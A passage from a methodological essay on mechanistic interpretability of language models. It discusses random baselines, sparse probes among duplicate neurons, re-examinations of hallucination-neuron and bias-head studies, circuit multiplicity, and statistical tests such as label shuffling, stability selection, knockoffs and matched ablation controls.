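- For the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M, the input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the final layers were clearly better than the random baseline.

BERT's other layers may still contain information about grammar despite these results. As the paper points out, the input embeddings already contain much of it, and it survives a pass through random layers. The baseline measures how much the trained layers add. This matters when looking for the components that compute a feature, because without the baseline, a neuron that merely passes on the word "awful" would be a strong candidate for computing sentiment.

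Random baselines also help in interpreting results from sparse autoencoders. In *SAEBench*, probes on the residual stream of a trained model reached 94% accuracy on the sparse probing tasks, compared with 84% for a randomly initialised model. If guessing gives 50%, the random model achieved more than three quarters of the trained model's improvement over guessing. Autoencoders fitted to the trained model still scored significantly higher on sparse probing than those fitted to the random one.

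The difference can disappear with other measures. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some with trained weights and some with random ones. In many settings, latents from the random models were about as easy for an automated system to explain as those from the trained models, and the reconstructions were about as good. A latent with a clear description can therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned.

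A fully random model is a blunt control for a shortlist of neurons, because it removes everything the layer learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives, such as randomising a single block of layers or rotating the activations. Rotation keeps all the linear information in a layer but mixes its neurons together, so comparing results before and after rotation tests whether the individual neurons are special. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control when they compared single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons did better, and selection inflation is unlikely to explain this because the researchers compared the best neuron with the best mixture.

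## When different candidate sets fit equally well

Even if every neuron on a shortlist really detects the feature, many other shortlists may fit equally well. When several neurons carry the same signal, a sparse probe needs only one of them, and which one it selects can depend on the penalty, the sample or an unreported setting.

### Two identical neurons

The earlier example with duplicate neurons showed that an L1 penalty doesn't determine how a probe divides weight between them. To see why, suppose the duplicates have weights w₁ and w₂. The probe's predictions depend only on the sum W = w₁ + w₂. Write w₁ = W/2 + d and w₂ = W/2 − d, where W is positive and d measures how uneven the division is. As long as neither weight is negative, the penalties are

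L1: |w₁| + |w₂| = W

L2: w₁² + w₂² = W²/2 + 2d²

Only the L2 penalty contains d, and it is lowest when d = 0, which is an even split. With W = 1:

| Weights | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A solver that starts from zero and updates one weight at a time tends to put all the weight on the neuron it reaches first. The selected neuron then depends on the order of the columns in the data, although the output looks like a finding about that neuron.

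Real neurons are rarely exact copies, so an L1 probe usually has a single best solution, but sampling noise can determine which neurons it includes. Suppose neuron A has a true correlation of 0.300 with the label, neuron B has 0.295, and the two correlate at 0.9 with each other. If the penalty is strong enough that the probe keeps only one of them, it keeps the one with the higher measured correlation. With 2,000 examples, the measured difference varies by about 0.01 from sample to sample, which is twice the true difference, so the probe would select B about three times in ten.

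These accidents add up over a shortlist. Suppose ten separate signals predict the label, and two equally good neurons carry each signal. Two researchers with different samples would each list ten neurons, with five in common on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33. With four neurons per signal, the overlap would be about 0.14. In either case, both lists would predict the label equally well.

Switching to an L2 penalty doesn't produce a better shortlist, because it leaves nearly every weight nonzero. The researcher still has to choose a cutoff in the ranking, and neurons that share a signal with many others rank too low. If ten near-copies share a total weight of 1, each gets about 0.1 and ranks below a neuron with a weight of 0.3 whose signal is weaker but not shared. The L1 and L2 shortlists can therefore differ greatly when neurons are highly correlated, so a large difference is a useful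 warning sign of such correlation.

### The case of the hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, made the claim about hallucination that Cavus and colleagues later re-examined. They reported that fewer than one in a thousand neurons can predict whether a model's answer is false, and they called these neurons H-Neurons. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the model each question from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten times with random sampling. Keep only the questions that it gets right every time or wrong every time. They kept 1,000 of each.
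2. Use another model, GPT-4o, to mark the words that contain the answer and leave out filler such as "The answer is".
3. Score every neuron's contribution at every token, and average the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.
4. Train an L1 probe to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses. Right answers and all non-answer tokens serve as negative examples. (The printed formula reverses the labels for right and wrong answers, but the text makes the intention clear.)
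5. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

The contribution of neuron j is

cⱼ = |aⱼ| ‖uⱼ‖ / ‖W₂a‖

where aⱼ is its activation, uⱼ is its vector of output weights, and W₂a is what the feedforward part of the layer adds to the residual stream. This is an improvement on raw activations. In an earlier example, a neuron detected French perfectly but had output weights of zero, and this score would be zero for it. Still, the score measures only how much a neuron adds to the stream, and later layers may ignore what it adds.

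Gao and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA when the selected neurons were suppressed. The search therefore favoured sets whose suppression does little harm to trivia answers. It kept about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

They then tested each probe on one response per question, with equal numbers of true and false answers. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ biomedical ones, and NonExist questions about things the researchers invented, such as a fictitious medicine. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent, followed in brackets by the accuracy of a probe on the same number of random neurons.

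| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
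| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The selected neurons did better than random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, usually by more than ten points. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on NonExist, where the selected neurons scored 43.1% and random neurons scored 50.6%. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that the selected neurons outperform random ones across all models and settings. But the overall pattern is still strong evidence of detection, especially because the probes were trained only on trivia and still worked on biomedical questions.

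The comparison with random neurons shows that the selected neurons are better than a typical set of the same size, but thousands of other sets could be just as good. The random neurons also did better than guessing on all three sets of real questions in every model, with scores between 53% and 68%. A few dozen randomly chosen neurons thus carry some information about whether an answer is true, which suggests that the signal is widespread. It would have been more informative to exclude the selected neurons, run the search again and measure how much worse the second set was.

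Gao and colleagues also multiplied each selected neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was running. They measured how often the model went along with something it should have resisted: a question with a false premise, a misleading passage, a user who doubts a correct answer, or a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the factor. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones, which presumably means increases of about nine and seven percentage points over the whole range. The rise wasn't always steady, and Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubting users more often at first and then less often as the factor increased.

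They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result. But they don't describe a control experiment that scales random neurons in the same way. Tripling the activations of any neurons that contribute a lot to the residual stream might disturb a model's ability to refuse or to correct a user, so the experiment can't show that these neurons have a special role in compliance.

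### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for any claim that a behaviour is localized in a few neurons. They applied these checks to their own version of the search, on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They ran the search separately on each dataset, with a fixed penalty and simpler rules for labelling answers. The results for Gemma are in the order TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, except in the last row.

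| Check | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | Above about 30% | 70%, 100%, 100% |
| Mean Jaccard overlap between sets from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 set that an L2 ranking also puts at the top | Below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Effect of suppressing the set, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No fixed threshold | See below |
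| Jaccard overlap between the sets for two datasets | At or near zero | 0.29, 0.08, 0 |

The first three rows are consistent with an L1 penalty picking one neuron from each of several groups of near-copies. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 share about 64% of their neurons. The L2 ranking and the L1 set shared only one of ten neurons for TriviaQA, two of eight for BioASQ and none of four for NQ-Open.

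Each check has weaknesses, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. The correlation check has no baseline. If most neurons in the model have a partner that correlates above 0.7, the result isn't specific to the selected neurons. The contribution score may create some of this correlation, because all neurons in a layer have the same denominator and their scores rise together when the layer's total output is small. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the best of 348,160 unrelated neurons reached a correlation of only 0.33 in the earlier calculation with 200 prompts.

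The resampling check can't distinguish duplicates from noise, because a list of neurons selected by chance that fail on new data would also change between samples. The results therefore need to be interpreted alongside performance on held-out data, which was good on TriviaQA and reached an AUROC of 0.974 on BioASQ but only 0.628 on NQ-Open. Resampling also makes a list look slightly less stable than it is, because each resampled set contains only about 63% of the distinct original examples.

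The sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons. If both sets were random draws from the whole model, the probability of this overlap would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But any two searches that pick up the same cue, even an uninteresting one such as answer length, would also overlap far more than random draws do. No neuron appears in the sets for all three datasets. Neuron 4,146 in layer 16 appears in the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets for Gemma and in the BioASQ set for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for later experiments, but they didn't ablate it on its own.

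### Does the re-examination pass its own tests?

The fourth check is the weakest part of the study. Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a statistically significant effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons, but their significance test compares suppression with no intervention.

| Accuracy | No intervention | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
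|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The one-point difference is five questions out of 500, and no test shows that it is more than noise. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the drop from suppressing the selected ones. Suppressing random neurons can evidently change accuracy by as much as suppressing the selected ones, so the study would need to test many random sets to show that the selected neurons are different.

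The direction of the effect also needs explaining. If the neurons caused hallucination, one might expect the model to answer more questions correctly without them, but accuracy fell. This could still fit the theory that they promote compliance, because the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, and a less compliant model may refuse more often. It would also fit general damage to the model, which Cavus and colleagues say they did not rule out. (Their set may also include neurons with negative weights, which Gao and colleagues excluded.)

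Another problem is their claim to have exceeded the original detection results. They compare their AUROC gaps, such as 0.311 on TriviaQA, with the original accuracy gaps of 0.149, 0.150 and 0.110. An AUROC gap is the distance above 0.5, while the original gaps are the percentage-point differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons, so the two measures have different scales and baselines. Cavus and colleagues also attribute the original gaps to a different family of models, but the numbers exactly match the original results for Gemma 3 4B: 76.9 − 62.0 = 14.9 on TriviaQA, 71.0 − 56.0 = 15.0 on BioASQ and 70.7 − 59.7 = 11.0 on NQ-Open.

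Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and on false answers, gives a fairer comparison. On the original's balanced test sets, it equals ordinary accuracy.

| Gemma 3 4B, tested on | Original, trained on TriviaQA | Re-examination, trained on TriviaQA | Re-examination, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.6% |
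| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% | 62.9% |

By this measure, the re-examination did better on BioASQ and worse on the other two. Even this comparison is rough, because the original study used about four times as many neurons and the two studies filtered their test answers differently. The data support the claim that a few neurons can detect hallucination in this model, but not the claim that the re-examination detected it better.

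These problems don't weaken the evidence against the claim of unique localization. That evidence comes from the correlations, the resampling and the L2 comparison, which don't depend on the intervention or on the comparison with the original.

### Two readings of one method

Sometimes two researchers get different candidates because the description of the method is ambiguous. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* audits DiffHeads, a method for finding attention heads responsible for social bias. The model answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and as fair if it declines to. DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly its output points in a reference direction, once over the unfair answers and once over the fair ones. The candidates are the heads that rank in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones.

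The original description doesn't specify whether the reference direction comes from the final layer or from the same layer as the head. In the audit, these two choices produced lists of ten heads with only two heads in common. This ambiguity explains much of the failed reconstruction mentioned earlier, in which rerunning the main procedure on Qwen 2.5 7B recovered three of the ten stored heads.

The two lists led to different conclusions about cause and effect. On 80 test questions, Qwen gave an unfair answer 76% of the time. Switching off the heads from the final-layer reading gave a rate of 78% and changed hardly any individual answers. Switching off the heads from the same-layer reading gave a rate of 87%, with eight fair answers becoming unfair and none changing in the other direction (p = 0.008). The first result suggests that the heads have no effect on fairness, and the second that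 removing them makes the model less fair. Neither supports the claim that removing them reduces bias.

The audit excludes the result for the final-layer reading in Llama 3.1 8B because 25 of the 80 answers had become impossible to classify. It attributes the apparent drop in unfairness, from 71% to 58%, to broken text.

The audit also shows that comparing an intervention only with the intact model can be misleading. It switched off ten sets of random heads in Qwen, drawn from the same layers as the stored candidates. Nine sets gave usable results, with unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, and five of those nine changed the answers significantly compared with the intact model. A significant change is therefore weak evidence that the method picked the right heads. A single random control isn't enough either, because its unfairness rate could fall anywhere in that range.

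Several explanations can also fit the same set of heads. Across heads, the fairness scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on answer length, which seemed to show that the method finds heads for length. Four more correlational checks supported this reading. Asking the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length broke the link between length and fairness. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores. Across all answers, the choice among the four prompts explained 64% of the variation.

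Even then, the audit couldn't establish that the heads respond to unfairness. In 59 of 60 brief answers, unfairness coincided with naming one of the groups, partly because the labelling rule looks for a group's name. No analysis of such data can distinguish a head that responds to unfair judgements from one that responds to words like "men" and "women".

### 15,840 ways to find a circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried thousands of combinations of analyst choices to measure how much a conclusion depends on them. The motivation is legal, since the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one.

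Mahale tested GPT-2 small on identifying who receives something in a sentence with two names. Seven choices varied, each with options from published software: the search objective, the ablation method, the altered prompts, the score for judging a circuit, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Just under half of these, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the threshold.

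A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it involves few or many components. There were nine different statements, and two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour is spread over many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28%) was that it depends on few components, mainly in late layers.

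Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. At least 2,067 of the 3,107 statements in the most common class come from circuits with 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the network. An analyst who keeps that many connections will describe the model differently from one who keeps ten.

Differences in circuit size also distort the measured overlap. Mahale reports a median Jaccard overlap of 4% and describes the circuits as almost disjoint. But a circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 has a Jaccard overlap with it of only 0.1%. According to the published counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so the overlap in those pairs could not have exceeded 4%. The reported median is therefore close to what the sizes alone would force.

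Because circuit size affects the results, Mahale reports them with size held constant. If the statement mentions only the layers, two combinations disagree 27% of the time when their circuits are the same size. Random circuits disagree 38% of the time, so the searches do find something. The 27% figure is the most useful in the study, but it is still too high for an audit. For circuits of exactly ten connections, the disagreement rises to 45%, compared with 73% for random circuits.

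Standardising any single choice left most of the disagreement between analysts in place. Fixing the score for judging circuits helped most, lowering the overall disagreement from 73% to 59%. Fixing the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts, lowered it by only 0.1 percentage points. More prompts would therefore have done little to reduce the disagreement, which comes mainly from the method. The study covers one small model and one task, so the percentages may be quite different for other models and tasks.

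### Different circuits with the same function

Two different lists can also each partly describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control that mixed the bands. For each of these five conditions, they drew three samples and ran a search that discards every connection whose removal barely changes the output. Across five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

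| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 71% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 45% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 14% |

The first two columns of numbers are Jaccard overlaps between pairs of circuits, and the last is a share of the full circuit's accuracy. Circuits for different bands overlap slightly less than circuits for the same band, and the difference is statistically reliable. A researcher who ran the search only once per band could easily have concluded that the model uses different circuits for rare and common words.

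To test that conclusion, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that the search had found for only one band. Specialised connections would have helped mostly with words from that band, but the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large. Random connections added almost nothing, so the connections found by the search were useful, but they helped nearly equally with every band. The remaining advantage for the band they came from, about two or three percentage points, disappeared under zero ablation.

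A circuit from one sample was also about as accurate on another sample from the same band as on its own, even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict common core and the full circuit. To check the tests, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same procedure detected the difference.

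This is good evidence that structural differences alone don't establish different mechanisms. It also suggests that comparing lists of connections exaggerates how much the candidate components differ, since two circuits can include the same heads but connect them through different routes. The common core touched 48% to 91% of the components in the circuits, and in the largest model it included all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of this kind of copying. Shortlists of heads may therefore differ less than the Jaccard overlaps suggest, although they can also differ greatly, as in the bias-head audit.

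Mahale rejects this explanation for the GPT-2 circuits. If the circuits all expressed one mechanism, they should succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

That argument is weaker than it looks. The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so they may not implement any mechanism well enough for their outputs to agree. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on whether they fail on the same 5% of examples. Two circuits could compute the answer the same way and still make unrelated errors, because each experiment ablated the rest of the model differently.

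The corresponding figure from the copying task isn't decisive either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but given their average accuracies of 88% to 96%, they would have agreed on about 79% to 92% even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence for a single mechanism comes from the transfer tests and the common core, and Mahale's study has no equivalent of these. Bayat Makou and colleagues also mostly kept the method fixed and obtained circuits that nearly all retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy, while Mahale varied the method and included circuits that barely worked.

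### Is there a single right answer to find?

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria for a good explanation leave only one candidate. More data can fix a shortage of evidence, but it can't help if two explanations agree on every possible observation that the criteria take into account. For example, a circuit can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on by computing either "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two algorithms give the same output for all four combinations of inputs, so a criterion based only on outputs can't distinguish them.

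Looking inside the network may not settle the question. Méloux and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux's team trained small networks on Boolean functions like the one above and listed every valid explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the function without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the internal states of one network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

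Exhaustive lists are possible only for toy networks, so the result doesn't show how many explanations a language model's behaviour has. A second paper by Méloux and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treats a discovered circuit as an estimate and measures its variance. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite it for the finding that gradient-based scores vary a lot between inputs. Averaging over more inputs reduces variance but doesn't fix a lack of identifiability. If several explanations are valid, the only remedies are a stricter criterion or a weaker claim.

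### Which claims survive?

Many uses of a shortlist don't need it to be unique. A hallucination detector that reads nine neurons is no worse because nine others would have worked too. The detection claim needs only good performance on new data, and the H-Neurons results provide that. The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open had no neuron in common, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ and the BioASQ probe 0.646 on NQ-Open. (The balanced accuracies were only 54% and 50%, so a detector would need a new decision threshold for each domain.)

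The claim that H-Neurons arise early in training still holds for the same reason. Gao and colleagues applied their probes to versions of the models from before instruction training, and the probes still did better than chance in all six. That result is about whether the signal is already present, so it would hold even if other neurons carried it equally well.

Steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, doesn't require a unique set either, but suppressing one neuron may do little if its duplicates still carry the signal. As the two French neurons in the earlier example showed, sets that are interchangeable for detection may have different effects when used for steering. A steering claim therefore needs its own evidence, including a comparison with many random sets and a check for general damage to the model.

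The claim that a behaviour is located in particular neurons does not hold when different sets fit equally well. Anyone who replies that the sets express one mechanism concedes this, because their claim is now about what the sets have in common rather than the listed neurons. That can be a good claim, but it needs evidence that the sets are interchangeable, as in the copying task. Nobody has tested this for the hallucination neurons. Until someone does, researchers could report each selected neuron together with all the neurons that correlate strongly with it, which would at least show readers how arbitrary the choice was.

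The number of neurons a probe selects is also weak evidence of how sparse a behaviour is. An L1 probe drops a neuron when another makes it redundant, so the count shows how few neurons the probe needs at a given penalty, and far more could carry the signal. Gao and colleagues emphasise that fewer than 0.1% of neurons are enough to detect hallucination, which makes the behaviour sound concentrated. But they selected about 35 neurons in the same model where Cavus and colleagues, using different labels and a different penalty, selected nine.

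## How to test a candidate after selecting it

A search may select a component by chance, or because it tracks something that merely accompanies the behaviour. A selected component may also have no effect on the model's output, or no more effect than components the search left out. No single test detects all of these errors. It makes sense to run the tests that reuse recorded activations first and those that need new runs of the model last.

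### Separate prompts for selecting, fitting and testing

The researcher should use one set of prompts to select components, a second to fit whatever depends on the selection, such as a probe's weights or a steering direction, and a third for the causal test. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) splits its data more finely than most studies. It examines autoencoder latents in a transformer that estimates which direction neutrinos came from. The transformer isn't a language model, but the statistical problem is the same. A million simulated events were divided into five parts: 75% for training the autoencoder, 10% for choosing its settings, 7% for finding latents that track a physical property, 6% for checking those latents and 2% for interventions.

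Causal searches need fresh data too. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched simulations of the fly nervous system for small sets of neurons that can perform a task. One search found a set that lowered the score for a walking rhythm by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the strict limit of 0.05. In 32 simulations with new random settings, the score fell by 0.078, so the set failed. This final test also used a more precise solver, which may explain part of the difference.

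When the data are split, the prompts used for selection contribute nothing to the final estimate. Neufeld and colleagues describe an alternative called data carving, which selects on part of the data, then estimates the effect from all of it and corrects for that part's role in the selection. Data carving is more powerful than splitting, but software for it is not readily available, and the correction needs an explicit selection rule. A researcher who picked some candidates by eye therefore has to rely on separate data.

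Testing a candidate on new prompts from the same template can't show whether the result depends on the template. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* selected neurons in Pythia 1B with 400 pairs of sentences like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and tested them on 192 other pairs. Swapping the final circuit's activations between the two sentences in a pair had 83% of the effect of changing the subject. The figure was 82% on sentences from Wikipedia, but fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb.

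Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also matched their positive and negative examples on five properties that might explain a latent's success. The AUROC of their strongest latent fell from 0.91 to 0.79, which was still high enough to pass. For refusal, a researcher could match prompts by length, topic and wording. This would expose a latent that only detects length, but not one that tracks a correlated property the researcher didn't anticipate.

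### Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search

The next test measures how good a result the search can produce from nothing:

1. Shuffle the labels among the prompts.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels, including any filter, the choice of layer, the tuning of the penalty and the selection itself.
3. Record the final score.
4. Do this 99 times and compute p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / 100.

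The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.01. Getting below 0.001 would take at least 1,000 shuffles.

The second step is easy to get wrong. The ten useless neurons from the earlier example reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the 200 prompts that the researcher had used to choose them. If the researcher keeps those ten neurons and only refits the probe to the shuffled labels, the shuffled probes score about 0.63. The real score beats all 99 shuffled scores, so p is 0.01 even though the neurons have nothing to do with refusal. If the researcher instead picks ten new neurons from all 348,160 after each shuffle, the shuffled probes also score about 0.92, and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01 and 1.

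Testing a probe against shuffled labels requires no new runs of the model. The shuffles should preserve the structure of the dataset. For example, if the prompts come in pairs that differ by one word, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs.

A low p-value from a label-shuffling test shows that the search found more than noise, but a list of ten neurons can pass when only one of them is related to the label. The test also can't distinguish a neuron that detects the intended feature from one that detects text length, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to both.

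### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability Selection*, proposed running the search on many random halves of the data and keeping only the components that it selects in a large share of them. They also derived a limit on the expected number of irrelevant components that get through:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where V is the number of irrelevant components kept, q is the average number that the search selects from each half, π is the share of halves in which a component must appear, and p is here the total number of components. If a search selects 20 of 1,024 heads each time and the cutoff is 75%, the limit is 400 / (0.5 × 1,024), or about 0.8 heads. The formula assumes that the search does better than guessing and that all irrelevant components are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is doubtful for real models, where some components are much noisier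 than others, so the limit is only a rough guide.

Stability selection handles duplicates badly. Suppose neurons A and B are identical and the search picks exactly one of them each time, choosing each about half the time. Both fall below the cutoff, and a stable signal disappears from the list. Stability selection also fails to remove stable confounds, since a length detector would be selected in every half of the data.

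Searches that involve random choices need repeating even on the same data, because different runs can give different results. Mahdavi and colleagues ran one search from seven random starting points. It found the published set of 148 neurons three times and a different set of 148 twice, and stalled at 319 and 4,046 neurons in the other two runs.

### Knockoffs

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, offer a way to limit the expected share of false entries on a list. For every neuron, the researcher generates a synthetic rival called a knockoff. It has the same correlations with the other neurons as the original does, but the researcher creates it without using the labels. An L1 probe, for example, then chooses among the originals and the knockoffs together. The score of neuron j is

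Wⱼ = |weight of neuron j| − |weight of its knockoff|

If the neuron adds no information about the label, it and its knockoff are equally likely to get the larger weight, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are luck. To keep the expected share of false entries below 10%, the researcher selects the neurons with Wⱼ ≥ t, where t is the smallest positive value for which

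(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

If 24 scores are above t and 2 are below −t, the ratio is (1 + 2)/24, or 12.5%. This exceeds the 10% limit, so t has to rise. If the higher t leaves 20 scores above and 1 below, the ratio is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%, and the 20 neurons pass. Because of the 1 added to the numerator, a list needs at least ten entries to pass at this level, so a shortlist of five heads can't pass.

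Knockoffs are hard to build for a whole language model. The original method needs at least as many prompts as neurons, and a later version needs a good model of how all the activations vary together. A researcher could use one set of prompts to narrow the neurons down to a few hundred and then use knockoffs on another set, but the guarantee would cover only those remaining neurons.

The method's definition of "false" is also awkward here. A neuron counts as a false entry if it adds no information once all the other neurons are known, so two exact copies of a perfect detector are both false entries.

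### Clusters instead of single neurons

Stability selection and knockoffs both mishandle duplicates because they select individual neurons. The researcher can fix this by selecting groups of correlated neurons instead. Without using the labels, the researcher computes the correlation between each selected neuron and every other neuron, and puts those above some threshold, such as 0.7, into its cluster. For ten neurons in Gemma 3 4B, this means about 3.5 million correlations, which take little compute and require no new runs. A cluster counts as selected whenever the search picks any of its members, so the cluster of A and B appears in every half of the data and passes easily.

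The knockoff method also has versions for groups. The threshold is still arbitrary. Neurons that are correlated on refused prompts may not be correlated in ordinary text, so the researcher should check the clusters on different prompts. A cluster may also contain inert members, like the French detector in the earlier example, and only an intervention can identify them.

### Leave-one-out pruning

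A shortlist may include components that contribute nothing once the others are present. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* started with one attention head and 21 neurons, most chosen by a gradient estimate and a few by hand. The researchers left out each neuron in turn, measured how much the circuit's necessity and sufficiency changed, and dropped the neuron that mattered least. After three rounds, which required testing 21 + 20 + 19 = 60 versions of the circuit, they stopped at 18 neurons.

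Measuring again after each removal keeps the researcher from dropping both of two duplicate components. The pruning used the 400 training pairs, so it was part of the selection, and the other 192 pairs had not been used before the final test.

In that test, replacing the activations of the head and the 18 neurons with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb form. Doing the same to the head and all the neurons in the relevant layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, removed 83%. However, the head alone accounts for 67%. Ten of the 18 neurons come before the head and send at least part of their signal through it. Ablating these neurons has less effect once the head is ablated, so leave-one-out pruning can understate their importance.

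The researchers also replaced the activations of all the other neurons in those layers with activations from random sentences. The model still chose the right verb form, even when the random sentence had a subject of the opposite number. The other neurons are therefore not needed while the 18 are intact. Neither pruning nor this test shows whether a different set of 18 could do the same job. The researchers say they made several judgement calls in constructing the circuit, and they don't claim to have found the smallest or best one.

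### The control decides the conclusion

A researcher who suppresses the selected neurons and sees a change needs to know what suppressing other neurons would have done. There are at least three reasonable choices of "other neurons":

- random neurons from anywhere in the model
- neurons from the same layers with similar activation sizes, or better, similar contributions to the residual stream
- unselected members of the same clusters.

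In an invented example, suppressing ten selected neurons lowers the refusal rate on new prompts by 6.0 percentage points. The researcher draws 99 control sets of ten neurons for each comparison.

| Control | Average drop (points) | Sets with a drop of 6.0 or more | p | Conclusion about the selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model only | – | – | – | Suppressing them lowers refusal |
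| Random neurons | 0.3 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 | They matter more than typical neurons |
| Same layers, similar activation size | 2.5 | 1 of 99 | 0.02 | They matter more than equally active neurons nearby |
| Unselected cluster members | 5.8 | 44 of 99 | 0.45 | They matter no more than their near-copies |

The experiment is the same in every row, but the first three rows seem to support the claim that these ten neurons are special, while the last undermines it. The random control is the weakest because many neurons in a model are almost inactive on any given prompt, and suppressing them does nothing. Matched sets should exclude neurons from the selected clusters, since otherwise the second and third controls overlap. Suppressing the selected neurons and their near-copies together is also useful, in case either group can compensate for the loss of the other.

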